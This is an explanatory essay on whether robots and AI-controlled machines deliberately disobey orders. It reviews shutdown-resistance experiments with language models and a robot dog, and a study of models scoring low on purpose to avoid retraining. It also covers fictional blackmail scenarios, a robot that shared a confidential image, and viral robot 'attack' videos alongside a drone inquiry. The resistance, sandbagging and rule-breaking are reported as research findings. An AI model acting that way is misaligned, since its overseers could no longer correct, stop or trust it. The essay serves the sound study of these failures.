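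The sceptical argument therefore relies on two senses of "belief". If a belief must mean something to the robot itself, perhaps no present robot has any, but a robot could still weigh an order against its task and act on the task. If a belief is just a representation that guides action, some robots already have beliefs. Keshet concludes that moral responsibility lies with the people who design, deploy and use these systems. One can agree with that and still expect some robots to override orders.

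### Why the safety question does not depend on consciousness

None of the four conditions requires feelings or awareness. Dennett makes the same point about the chess computer, whose moves one can predict from its goals without deciding whether it is conscious. A robot that values a full battery at 10 and obedience at 2 will drive out through the gate whether or not it is conscious, and moving the charging point or giving the order more weight would keep it in the yard. Consciousness may matter a great deal to whether a robot deserves blame or whether people can wrong it, but the guard can work out how to stop the robot without knowing whether it is conscious.

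## What experiments with language models show about deliberate disobedience

In February 2026, Palisade Research's *Technical Report* described a robot dog controlled by a language model. While patrolling a room, the robot acted to avoid shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common, but it still happened in simulation.

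This is closer to defiance than anything in the incidents described so far. The robot acted after its camera showed a person pressing a button marked as its shutdown button, so the signal had probably reached the part of the program that chose its actions. It could have complied by carrying on. The physical result is imprecise, since 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. It is harder to tell why the robot did it. It may have had a drive to keep itself running, it may have been trying to finish its patrol, or it may have misinterpreted which of its instructions mattered more.

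### One test with five sets of instructions

Most of the evidence about the cause comes from a related, earlier Palisade test that didn't involve a robot. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do, built its own version for *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. A language model types a command to fetch each of a series of maths problems and has to submit all its answers at the end. When it fetches the third problem, it also receives a message that the next fetch will shut the machine down. To comply, the model has to fetch the next problem anyway and lose the chance to submit its answers.

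The team ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's models.

| Version of the test | Complied |
|---|---|
| Original wording, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same priority, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
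| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates the model's disobedience. The team counted any response other than immediately fetching the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to submit the answers early or save them, whereas Palisade counted only successful interference with the shutdown. The original wording also gave notice of a shutdown without telling the model to allow it, so the model had no shutdown instruction to defy.

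The 16% of runs that failed despite the warning matter more, because they did include an order, and in some of them the model tried to interfere with the shutdown. In every one, the model wrote in its reasoning about finishing the maths task or at least not losing its progress. It often also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. It did so in 33% of the failures under the original wording (roughly 310 runs) and 89% of those with the warning (roughly 140). The warning therefore eliminated nearly all the failures in which the model didn't raise this possibility, but only about half of those in which it did.

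Google DeepMind infers from these results that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance. The same user had ordered the model to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without specifying which order took priority. The resistance disappeared when the instructions made the priority clear, and also when the team removed the conflict by moving the shutdown to the end. A survival drive should instead have increased resistance in the version with a threat to wipe the model. Given the same clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

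This is good evidence against a strong survival drive, but it doesn't exclude a weak one, because zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. If the model treats the whole situation as a puzzle, it may not treat the threat of being wiped as real. The clarified wording also told the model to keep fetching problems, so it changed two things at once. The team had noticed that the model sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether as a way of accepting a shutdown, so some of the earlier "resistance" was a failed attempt to comply.

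### Where resistance persisted

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials of Palisade's version of the experiment on 13 models. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to.

Models differed widely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three that resisted shutdown most, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, did so in 88% to 95% of trials when nothing told them to allow it. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% or less in OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%. Only an instruction that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced it to 2%.

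Some of these instructions do not seem ambiguous. In a small replication on o4-mini published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, the original wording asked the model to allow shutdown even if it had not completed its task. Most people would think this made it clear enough which order took priority, yet the model still bypassed the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs. It never did so with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's. For wording as clear as the original, a better explanation than ambiguity might be that the model doubted whether the shutdown message was genuine, or that it gave the instruction too little weight.

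Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Developers generally intend the system prompt to carry more authority. This matters for a robot, whose rules about stopping would naturally go in the system prompt. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that a model treats even a firm instruction as only one more consideration to weigh.

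Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own version of the test and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. The team took this as further evidence that small changes in wording have large effects, which make the test too noisy to measure any mild preference for survival. That is a fair reason not to infer a survival drive from the test, but someone who writes a seemingly clear instruction still has no way of knowing whether its wording will work.

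Thorstad gives four reasons for not drawing strong conclusions from the resistance: the models could not do serious harm in the test, it was one study of one task, most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions eliminated it in the other models. The robot dog experiment weakens the second reason, since it shows similar behaviour in a different task. But the same research group ran it, and it involves a similar conflict between a task and a shutdown.

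### Is an outweighed goal still a goal?

Critics of Google DeepMind's study accepted its numbers but not its explanation. They think the model infers that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, which gives it a reason to avoid one. In their view, a sufficiently explicit instruction outweighs that reason without removing it. Likewise, a large enough penalty for breaking orders would keep the patrol robot in the yard, but the robot would still value a full battery.

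The researchers replied that the critics had conflated two reasons a model may avoid shutdown. Someone may have just given it a task that shutdown would interrupt, or training may have given it a general tendency to preserve itself, whatever its task. They argued that the first reason, together with ordinary instruction-following, explains all the results, so the test provides no evidence of the second. The difference matters to them because people can control a goal that comes from an assigned task. If a developer can write in plain language that shutdown always comes first, and the model obeys, the problem is manageable.

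The critics were not reassured, because a model with no lasting wish to survive could still work out again, with each new task, that staying switched on is useful. Developers would also have to anticipate each harmful shortcut to forbid it. One critic suggested replacing the maths task with a goal instilled by training. The researchers expected stronger resistance in that case, so they do not think their reassuring result would necessarily carry over.

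The same critic compared the test to a quiz in which you are told to let anyone who asks take your pen. Nobody would respond by hiding the pen. The authors thought an escape room was a better comparison, because a player who hears that picking up the key will end the game early may assume that the real puzzle is to get the key without ending the game.

The two research groups disagree less than the argument suggests, since Schlatter and colleagues also attribute the resistance to unfinished tasks. A robot counts as defiant if it registers an order and chooses to finish its task instead of obeying, whether or not it has a drive to survive. The escape-room explanation is a bigger obstacle to classifying the resistance as defiance, because a model that treats the order as part of a game has not registered it as an order. Grok 4's resistance, at 67%, is therefore a stronger candidate for defiance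 than Gemini's, at 16%, though Grok's reasoning would be needed to tell whether it also treated the order as part of a puzzle.

In March 2026, Gerson and Aditya reported the same confusion in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, this time in a test where models seemed to fail arithmetic on purpose. The models had read in a document that a score above 50% would lead to retraining instead of deployment. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, and o3 in 31.6%. Some of R1's reasoning showed that it thought the user *wanted* a low score. When the researchers made it clearer that the user did not want this, but left the threat in place, the rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and 0% for o3.

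*AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* (2026), a forum post, reports a similar pattern in fictional scenarios where a model can blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die. Repeated warnings reduced misbehaviour only a little, while a detailed ranking of goals reduced it much more. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never misbehaved in any version, but Gemini 3 Pro often did, and it treated the scenarios as puzzles in its reasoning. This is weak evidence about how the models would behave in real situations, because each combination of model, scenario and goal was run only 10 times and the models often recognised that they were being tested.

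### Anecdotes, apes and a robot that could not dock

Researchers have read too much meaning into behaviour before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported that the chimpanzee Washoe had signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

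Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make four criticisms of scheming research. Many claims rest on anecdotes, studies often have no hypothesis or control condition, nobody has a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and researchers attribute beliefs and desires to models without sufficient evidence. For example, one study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although the model might have just played badly.

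They also discuss the shutdown test, in which a model ordered both to finish its problems and to shut down may waver between the two. They compare this to a model that has been told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. The structure is the same, but nobody would be alarmed if the model sometimes recommended one dessert and sometimes the other.

The comparison is a good argument against inferring a motive from the menacing story around a test. A heavy robot that wavers between finishing its round and stopping is still dangerous, whatever its motive. Google DeepMind's study also meets much of the demand for control conditions, and its results fit the dessert explanation.

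An incident at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical jobs, shows how misleading an anecdote can be. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), language models steered a small wheeled robot through an office on errands such as delivering butter. During early development, the charging dock malfunctioned while the robot's battery was running down, and the software kept instructing Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model in control, to redock.

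It first gave sensible replies, reporting that docking had timed out with the battery at 19% and suggesting that someone check the dock. After about 20 more attempts, it was producing pages of melodrama, including a claim that the system had achieved consciousness and "chosen chaos", a self-diagnosis of docking anxiety and a musical about the dock. It also quoted HAL's line from *2001*, "I'm afraid I can't do that, Dave".

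Taken literally, that line is a refusal, but it does not meet the ability condition for defiance because the dock was broken and the robot could not have complied. A better explanation is that the model had received the same failed order repeatedly and continued the pattern with material from films and jokes about robots. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

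*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has judges consider what a model's reply tries to do about its shutdown and ignore how emotional it sounds. That rule would have classified the episode correctly, because a musical about a charging dock does nothing to prevent a shutdown. A model can also write politely while making a real attempt to avoid shutdown.

The incident led Andon Labs to test whether a low battery would make a model break rules. Staff led the models to believe that the charger was broken and offered to fix it in return for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, possibly without understanding that the document was confidential. GPT-5 declined to share what was on the screen but revealed where the laptop was. Determining whether the low battery affected either answer would require making the same request to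 a fully charged robot.

The best model completed 40% of the ordinary errands, compared with 95% for people steering the same robot. The models failed mostly through lack of competence, for example by getting lost after turning too far. One robot drove off the edge of some stairs while trying to photograph them as a warning. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

### Consistent and random errors

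A robot that keeps choosing the same wrong action is easier to suspect of having a goal than one that does something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turn this idea into a measurement by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

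Suppose two robots have orders to stop at a gate. The first always stops 3 metres beyond it, so its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its error is 9. The second stops 3 metres beyond the gate half the time and 3 metres short of it the other half. On average it stops at the gate, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 9 and its error is also 9. The first robot has an incoherence of 0 and the second has an incoherence of 1, and only the first appears to be aiming for a particular spot.

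Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 samples of each. The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned or acted for longer. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the random share stayed level or rose. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every sample when asked about its own disconnection, whereas a stable preference for staying on would probably produce more consistent answers.

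Averaging many attempts reduces the random part of the error, but this is of limited use to a robot, because it cannot average 30 drives through a gate. Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That forecast has an exception for badly specified objectives. Bias can come from a model departing from its training objective or from the objective itself being wrong, and the tasks in the study had well-defined right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that where the objective is badly specified, the second kind of bias will become the main source of error as models improve. A capable robot with the wrong reward could therefore fail consistently.

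The split alone also can't identify a motive. For a yes-or-no outcome with the same right answer every time, the random share is 1 minus the failure rate. Resistance in 97% of trials is therefore almost all bias, but a model that misreads the same sentence every time would produce the same figure. The robot dog's 52% counts as about half random, even if the model had the same goal in every trial and small differences in the camera images changed the outcome.

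### Newer tests on robots

When controlling robots, models released in 2026 have mostly erred by obeying orders they should refuse, rather than by disobeying. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) gave seven leading models harmful instructions, first as text and then while they controlled a pair of simulated robot arms. They refused 73% of the requests in text but only 18% to 25% when controlling the robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none when it controlled the physical robot. Some models failed to notice the hazard, while others recognised it and went ahead.

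In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave four such instructions to models controlling physical robot arms, with 20 trials for each model and task. Four of the six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, usually refused to stab a baby doll. No model refused any of the other three instructions more than 5% of the time, including one to put a can of compressed air on a burner.

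Declining these orders would have been a designed refusal, so the low rates do not show that the same models would accept a shutdown. They do show that a model's behaviour in text can be a poor guide to its behaviour in a robot. Google DeepMind's 100% may therefore not carry over to robots, because it came from a model typing commands.

Two other experiments tested what happens when a person interrupts a moving robot. In *HODAgent* (2026), a user told a humanoid to stop while it was walking to an entrance. A robot running a standard language-model agent continued to the entrance, while one running a redesigned agent stopped and waited. A program that reads new messages only between actions would produce this failure, because it would not read the order to stop until the walk was over.

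*CIRRA* (2026) used a Unitree G1 humanoid that walked between two tables and handled objects. Each action had a rule for when a new instruction could interrupt it: immediately, at the next safe point, or only after the action was finished. With these rules, the robot switched at the right moment every time. Three planners without the rules did so in at most 51.6% of episodes on average.

So those planners mishandled interruptions about as often as the simulated robot dog resisted shutdown. But the planners had no information about when to interrupt an action, which means their errors came from a missing rule. The robot dog took a new action directed at the shutdown itself rather than just continuing what it was doing, which is much harder to explain by a late message or a missing rule about timing.

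## Why people see defiance in a faulty robot

Bystanders can see a robot move, but they rarely know what its instructions were or what its program was doing, so they have to guess. Several experiments have tested which movements lead people to guess that a robot acted on purpose.

### A robot that cheats at rock-paper-scissors

An early one was *No Fair!! An Interaction with a Cheating Robot* (2010), by Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati. Hart, in *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, describes how people at Yale played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a childlike humanoid, in one of three conditions:

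- Control: Nico played fairly throughout.
- Verbal cheat: in three rounds that it had lost or tied, Nico announced that it had won.
- Action cheat: in three such rounds, Nico also changed its hand to the winning symbol.

People thought the robot was malfunctioning when it cheated verbally, but thought it was cheating when it did so through an action. Those who saw the action cheat were more engaged and attributed more agency to the robot, meaning an ability to act on its own intentions, while the control group was bored.

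One of the researchers was controlling Nico remotely, so the false announcements were not malfunctions and only the researchers intended to cheat. But a false announcement could look like a malfunction, because the robot's camera might have misread the player's hand. When the robot changed its own hand afterwards, it seemed to know that it had lost and to want to win.

Whether people see a robot as an agent depends on its apparent motive as well as its movement. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2015 experiment by Litoiu and colleagues in which a robot cheated to win, to lose or to tie. People were more likely to see it as an agent if it cheated to win.

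Yasuda and colleagues then tested whether other bad behaviour has the same effect. Eighty people, 20 in each condition, played 30 rounds against a Nao. On two occasions when it lost, the robot changed its hand to win, swore, insulted the player or, in the control condition, stretched its hand. Those two rounds made up 6.7% of the game, and the control group spoke 6.5% of its words in them, about what one would expect if stretching had no effect. The share was 10% in the swearing group, 15% in the insult group and 35% in the cheating group. After the game, only the cheating group was significantly more likely than the control group to describe the robot as an agent. But the cheating group did not differ significantly from the swearing and insult groups on this measure, so the experiment is weak evidence that cheating makes a robot seem more like an agent than other bad behaviour does.

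According to a Grantome summary of the Yale group's research grant, people continued to see the cheating robot as a social agent even after evidence to the contrary.

People do make some allowance for machines. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014), 179 people watched videos of either a person or a Nao robot playing the board game Battleship. The player sometimes cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire. On a 7-point scale, cheating raised the player's intentionality rating from 5.02 to 5.81 for the person but only from 4.91 to 5.29 for the robot. The difference between the two increases fell just short of statistical significance. The robot scored nearly 5 even when it played honestly, so viewers already saw a good deal of intention in it.

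### Reading meaning into a pause

In an experiment at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, 38 people helped a wheeled robot called Fetch tidy away cups while researchers studied whether changing how it sped up and slowed down affected people's opinion of it. Unplanned failures occurred on 8% to 9% of its 760 trips, usually because Fetch had trouble calculating a path. It stood still while the camera in its head tilted up and down. If it had found no path after 25 seconds, its navigation software classed it as stuck and turned it on the spot to free it.

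Participants interpreted the same behaviour in different ways. One wrote that Fetch had "checked surroundings very well", and another wrote that it was taking longer to make a decision. A third thought the robot was confused, and called it "more confident" when the next round went smoothly. Someone else thought it had lost control, and one participant asked whether it was normal for the robot to keep lowering its eyes towards his groin.

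Some of this may have been only a manner of speaking, since "it hesitated" is easier to write than "its path planner timed out". *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) warns that people may describe the same robot's mind very differently depending on how researchers ask. The wording of a question can also lead people to supply a motive. In *Robot Gaze Behavior Affects Honesty in Human-Robot Interaction*, 33 people told truths and lies to the humanoid iCub, which sometimes looked up at random. When the researchers asked why it did so, 23 said it was showing doubt or suspicion, and only one suspected that the movement was random. People who have just been lying may be especially ready to see suspicion, but a witness could just as easily supply a motive when an investigator asks, "Why did the robot do that?"

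Technical knowledge only partly protects people from misreading a robot's behaviour. Stedtler, Harrison and Fantasia (2026), in *Helping or watching it happen*, note that both experts and laypeople often struggle to connect what they see a robot do with its cause. In their experiment, 17 people played noughts and crosses against a humanoid called Epi and learned only afterwards that a person had chosen its moves.

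### From intention to blame

Whether people think a robot acted intentionally also affects whom they blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, uses a model by Malle and colleagues in which people judge whether someone caused the harm and whether they did so intentionally. If the harm was unintentional, blame depends on whether they had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. So a viewer who believes that a robot meant to kick someone may blame only the robot, while one who thinks the kick was an accident has a reason to ask who let a person stand within reach.

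Studies conflict on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which they judged a self-driving car's crash more harshly than a human driver's.

*Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* found that emotional information about a robot can also make it seem more intentional, and warns that people who associate robots with negative actions may wrongly hold them responsible. A headline that calls a robot's movements an "attack" could have this effect before anyone watches the video.

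People accept some disobedience from robots. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants read short scenarios in which someone gave a robot an unsafe order. On a 7-point scale, they rated their trust in the robot at 2.84 if it complied, 6.11 if it refused out of concern about harm, and 6.20 if it suggested something safer. These refusals came with a good reason, but a faulty robot usually gives none, leaving onlookers to think of one themselves.

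### The kick in Shaoxing

On 7 September 2026, a humanoid robot in Shaoxing, in China's Zhejiang province, kicked a remote control out of an engineer's hand. adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026) describes the video. A few seconds after the engineer starts the robot's program, it makes some rapid movements, turns towards him and kicks the controller away. He dodges another movement, retrieves the controller and backs off. The robot then leans forward in what looks like a martial-arts bow. Khaama Press reports that the robot missed with its first kick and hit the controller with its second, which makes it look more determined because the hit resembles a second attempt.

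Some viewers called the kick an attack, while others asked whether the robot had malfunctioned. The idea of an attack understandably caught on, since the kick, like the changed hand in rock-paper-scissors, seemed to benefit the robot by disarming the person controlling it.

Reports disagree about what the robot's makers said and who they are. *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), published by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, reports that the developers blamed either a fault in the control system's feedback or a miscalibrated motion sensor. Khaama Press reports that they had not announced a cause. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while Libero 24x7's *Cina, robot fuori controllo*, which summarises an article in La Repubblica,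 identifies it as a Unitree.

Libero's *Robot sferra un calcio a un ingegnere durante un collaudo in Cina* says the robot was running preset sequences of movements. The bow may be the best clue to what happened, because if one of these sequences was a martial-arts routine, the bow and the kicks were probably part of it, and the engineer was standing too close. That would make the case similar to the kick at the amusement park in Urumqi. A miscalibrated sensor could also have turned the routine towards him. If the robot's foot reaches 1 metre, a heading error of 30 degrees moves the end of the kick by about half a metre. Hitting the controller is weak evidence of aim, because people hold a remote control in front of them, where a kick towards the body is likely to hit it first.

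The program, the robot's logs and the engineer's intended position are unknown. A second summary on Libero 24x7 names the engineer as Eren Chen and reports that he spread the video himself, so the kick could also have been a stunt. But these accounts mention only one command before the kick, the one that started the program, and the robot carried it out. They mention no order to stop or stay back that the robot could have defied.

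### The shove in Saratov

The other video comes from Volga Store 64, an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. Mint's *Russian store robot video viral* reports that the shop posted it on Instagram on 31 August 2026. A customer holds out his hand to a humanoid that the shop presented as a consultant named Semyon. When it does not respond, he pushes it. The robot moves towards him, swinging its arms and kicking, and he backs away. It then seems to turn towards the staff trying to contain it, until one of them grabs it from behind. There were no reports of injuries.

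*Robot in Russian Store Kicks Back After Being Pushed* (Guevara, 2026) describes the kick as retaliation and reports that the video has more than nine million views. *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* (Ameesha S, 2026) reports that some viewers claimed the robot was defending itself, while others asked whether someone was controlling it remotely. The manufacturer has given no official explanation, and Kiến Thức notes that the robot's model and operator are also uncertain. Mint lists a balance response, a faulty orientation sensor, remote control and a staged advertisement as possible causes.

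The balance explanation seems flawed, because a robot pushed from the front should step backwards, but this one moved forwards.

A simplified model of walking shows how that could happen. It treats the robot as a weight balanced on a stiff leg. If a push sets the weight moving at speed v, the robot can come to rest by placing its foot a distance d away in the direction of the fall, where

d = v √(h/g).

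Here h is the height of the weight and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. If the weight is 0.8 metres up and moving backwards at 0.5 metres per second, d is about 14 centimetres.

Suppose the robot overreacts and puts its foot 30 centimetres back. Its body slows down, stops before it is above the foot, and tips forwards again. If we ignore the time the step takes and any energy losses, the body passes its starting point at 0.5 metres per second, heading towards the customer. The robot has to throw a leg forward to catch itself, which can look like a kick, and arms that swing for balance can look like punches. If a sensor misjudged the direction of the fall, even the first step could go the wrong way.

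A person who pushes a robot stands in line with the push, so a robot that rocks back and forth along that line will repeatedly move towards them. Staff who grab the robot push or pull it in new directions, and it may then seem to turn on them as well.

This explains a sudden lunge better than a long advance. Mint reports that the robot moved almost immediately after the push, but Kiến Thức describes it swaying, stopping briefly and then setting off again. If it did stop, it had probably regained its balance, and something else started the second movement, such as a stored routine or a person with a remote control. A shop that posts its own video also has an interest in the video being dramatic. As with the H1 that thrashed on its crane, the footage isn't enough to determine the cause.

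Even if the robot had meant to hit back, that would be aggression and not necessarily defiance. To show defiance, someone would still have to show that the robot had registered an instruction, such as a standing rule against touching customers, and had chosen to break it.

### Calling everything a glitch

People can also dismiss defiance too quickly. Libero's article on Shaoxing rules out a rebellion, arguing that present humanoids follow well-defined code and can't make autonomous decisions. It then attributes the kick directly to a wrong response to a command, an error in the balancing algorithm or a glitch in mapping the surroundings, but gives no evidence for any of the three. Its general argument also fails for language-model robots. Palisade's robot dog chose its own actions, including some aimed at avoiding a shutdown.

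Experiments show that people can overlook a robot's bad decisions when its movements look normal. For *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched videos of a robot handling objects such as a water bottle. When it forgot a step or chose the wrong action, they often reported that it had trouble moving the bottle. Some viewers counted putting a reusable thermos in the trash as a success. *Should robots display what they hear?* also notes that people may treat a technical error as entirely appropriate behaviour.

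Real defiance could be just as hard to notice. If a robot registers an order to stop but carries on because it is trying to finish its patrol, onlookers will probably assume that the button or the radio has failed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 10,000 robot incidents involve defiance. Of those 10, 5 look hostile, and about 500 of the other 9,990 do too. Someone who calls every hostile-looking incident defiance will flag about 505 incidents, be right about 5 of them, and miss the 5 cases of defiance that don't look hostile. Always answering "glitch" would be right 99.9% of the time but miss all 10 cases.

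Those 10 cases may matter more than one would expect from so few, because a model that puts its task ahead of an order to stop could be running on every robot in a fleet.

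## How robot incidents are investigated

Onlookers are poor judges of why a robot misbehaved, so finding out usually takes someone who can examine the robot, read its records and interview the people who were there. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposes that inquiries into robot accidents follow the practice of aviation, the railways and healthcare, and establish what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again.

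### Learning and blame

Such an inquiry is mainly meant to make future accidents less likely, so investigators keep it separate from any attempt to assign blame. In aviation, nobody may use the information from a major accident inquiry to punish individuals or pursue legal claims against companies. This makes witnesses more willing to talk. The guard who propped the patrol robot's gate open is more likely to admit it if they cannot lose their job for doing so. Police, courts and regulators can still hold people responsible, but they must run their own inquiries.

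Winfield and colleagues recommend why-because analysis for finding out why an accident happened. Investigators draw a graph that links each event to the events and conditions that caused it, and test each link by asking whether the event would still have happened without that cause.

Their fictional example is Rose, an elderly woman who fell off a chair while reaching into a high cupboard. Her care robot failed to call for help. It had lost its connection to the hub that passed on readings from sensors around the home, and a cleaner's disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's own sensors. Rose had also forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but the bracelet sent its signal through the same hub, so the alarm would have failed even if she had been wearing it. They therefore list a backup connection for the robot as their first recommendation and a reminder about the bracelet as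 their fifth.

The test can mislead when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. The hub was down and the bracelet was in a drawer, so fixing only one of these problems would not have made the bracelet alarm work. Testing them one at a time would rule out both, so investigators have to list both.

### The Airspeeder at Goodwood

On 4 July 2019 the Airspeeder Mk II, a 95 kg drone with four propellers, flew away during a demonstration at Goodwood Aerodrome in West Sussex. The Australian company Alauda had built it as a three-quarter-size version of a planned racing aircraft that would carry a person. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), which investigates flying accidents in Britain, published the findings of its official inquiry in *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021).

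About 65 seconds after take-off, in front of some 200 guests, the drone levelled off during a turn without a command from its pilot. The pilot alerted a colleague, who tried to stop the motors with a kill switch, a separate radio device, but it had no effect. The drone climbed for more than four minutes to about 8,000 feet, entering airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a wheat field 40 metres from occupied houses and about 700 metres outside its operating area, but nobody was hurt.

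Alauda had designed the aircraft to respond to a lost signal in this way, although an onlooker might have thought that it had taken over from its pilot. The flight controller kept the last throttle setting and used its motion sensors to level the aircraft. A tilted drone uses part of its thrust to move sideways. To hold its height at a tilt of 30 degrees, for example, it needs about 15% more thrust than its weight. If it then levels off without reducing the throttle, the extra thrust pushes it upwards. The Airspeeder was already climbing as it turned, so it had even more extra thrust.

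The lost link was a malfunction, unless somebody jammed it on purpose. The climb is harder to classify. It matched the program, which makes it mis-specified behaviour, but it was a malfunction when judged against the safety document in which Alauda had told the regulator that a drone without input from its pilot would "lose altitude gradually and crash land". The AAIB points out that this was true only once the battery ran out, after up to eight minutes.

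### The kill switch

A crew member used the kill switch by typing a command on a laptop. A transmitter dangling from the laptop's USB cable sent the command by radio, on a different frequency from the pilot's. A circuit board on the drone then opened a relay, an electrically operated switch, in the flight controller's power supply. Without power, the controller would send no commands and the motors would stop.

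The relay was "normally closed", so it let current through unless the board opened it. A dead battery, a loose wire or a lost signal anywhere between the laptop and the relay therefore left the drone flying. The radio link was also one-way. The drone could not confirm that it was still in contact, so the crew could discover a failure only by trying the switch. The switch had worked on the ground before take-off, but nobody had checked its signal across the display area.

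Alauda chose this wiring so that a fault in the kill switch would not bring down a drone that was otherwise under control. The AAIB considered a "normally open" relay more acceptable over an area that the crew had cleared of people. Such a relay lets current through only while the board holds it closed, so the drone would fall at once if the board lost power.

However, a normally open relay would not have covered every failure. If the board was working and only the radio command was missing, the board would have kept the relay closed. To cover that case, the board would also have to open the relay whenever a regular signal from the ground stopped. The AAIB similarly suggests triggering the kill switch automatically as soon as the drone loses the pilot's signal.

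### What the inquiry could not establish

The Airspeeder had no flight recorder, and no rule required one. It had two cameras, and people on the ground had filmed the display. A specialist calculated the drone's path by comparing landmarks in the footage, such as runway markers, with survey data. The drone had reached 25 metres per second, more than twice its limit of 11, and had flown partly inside the buffer zone between the display and the spectators. The footage showed no failure of the motors or propellers before the pilot lost control.

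The AAIB thought that radio interference or a failure of the onboard control system had probably broken the link, but could not determine which. The pilot's transmitter was using a hundredth of the power that Alauda had used in Australia, on a frequency that mobile phone networks may also use. On the other hand, the box containing the drone's controls came from a second Airspeeder that had landed hard the day before, and nobody had inspected it in detail.

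The motors kept running for minutes, so the flight controller had power and the relay must have stayed closed. The radio receiver could still have failed by itself, as could any of the loose jumper wires on the kill-switch board.

The crash damaged much of the remaining evidence. The receiver was in pieces, and the relay and a power lead had come off the kill-switch board. If either had come off in flight, the switch would have been disabled, but both could have come off on impact. After investigators reattached them, the switch worked every time, which shows only that the other parts were sound.

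Alauda's staff had also disturbed the wreckage before the investigators arrived. They had removed the main battery and disconnected the wires between the controller and the motors. When the battery later became warm, they took it apart and disposed of its cells before the AAIB could inspect them. Making a damaged battery safe was reasonable, and the loss may not have mattered much, since the motors had run until that battery was nearly empty. The loss of a smaller battery could have mattered more. The flight controller and the kill switch each had one, and only one of the two was found. If the missing battery belonged to the kill switch and came loose in flight, that alone would explain why the switch failed.

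In a report submitted 48 days after the accident, Alauda told the regulator that the crew had not used the kill switch because the drone was above the crowd. The chief pilot later confirmed a different sequence of events, and the company could not establish where the written version had come from. A recorder that logged the arrival of each command would have shown whether the drone received the order to stop. Alauda's own inquiry blamed a conflict of radio frequencies, but the surviving evidence is too weak to be confident of that.

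The AAIB could still work out how to prevent a similar accident, because with this design either kind of link failure would have caused a fly-away. Its 15 recommendations cover radio surveys, build standards, safety systems and data recorders, among other things. Several are for the Civil Aviation Authority, which had approved the flights the day before the accident without inspecting the drone.

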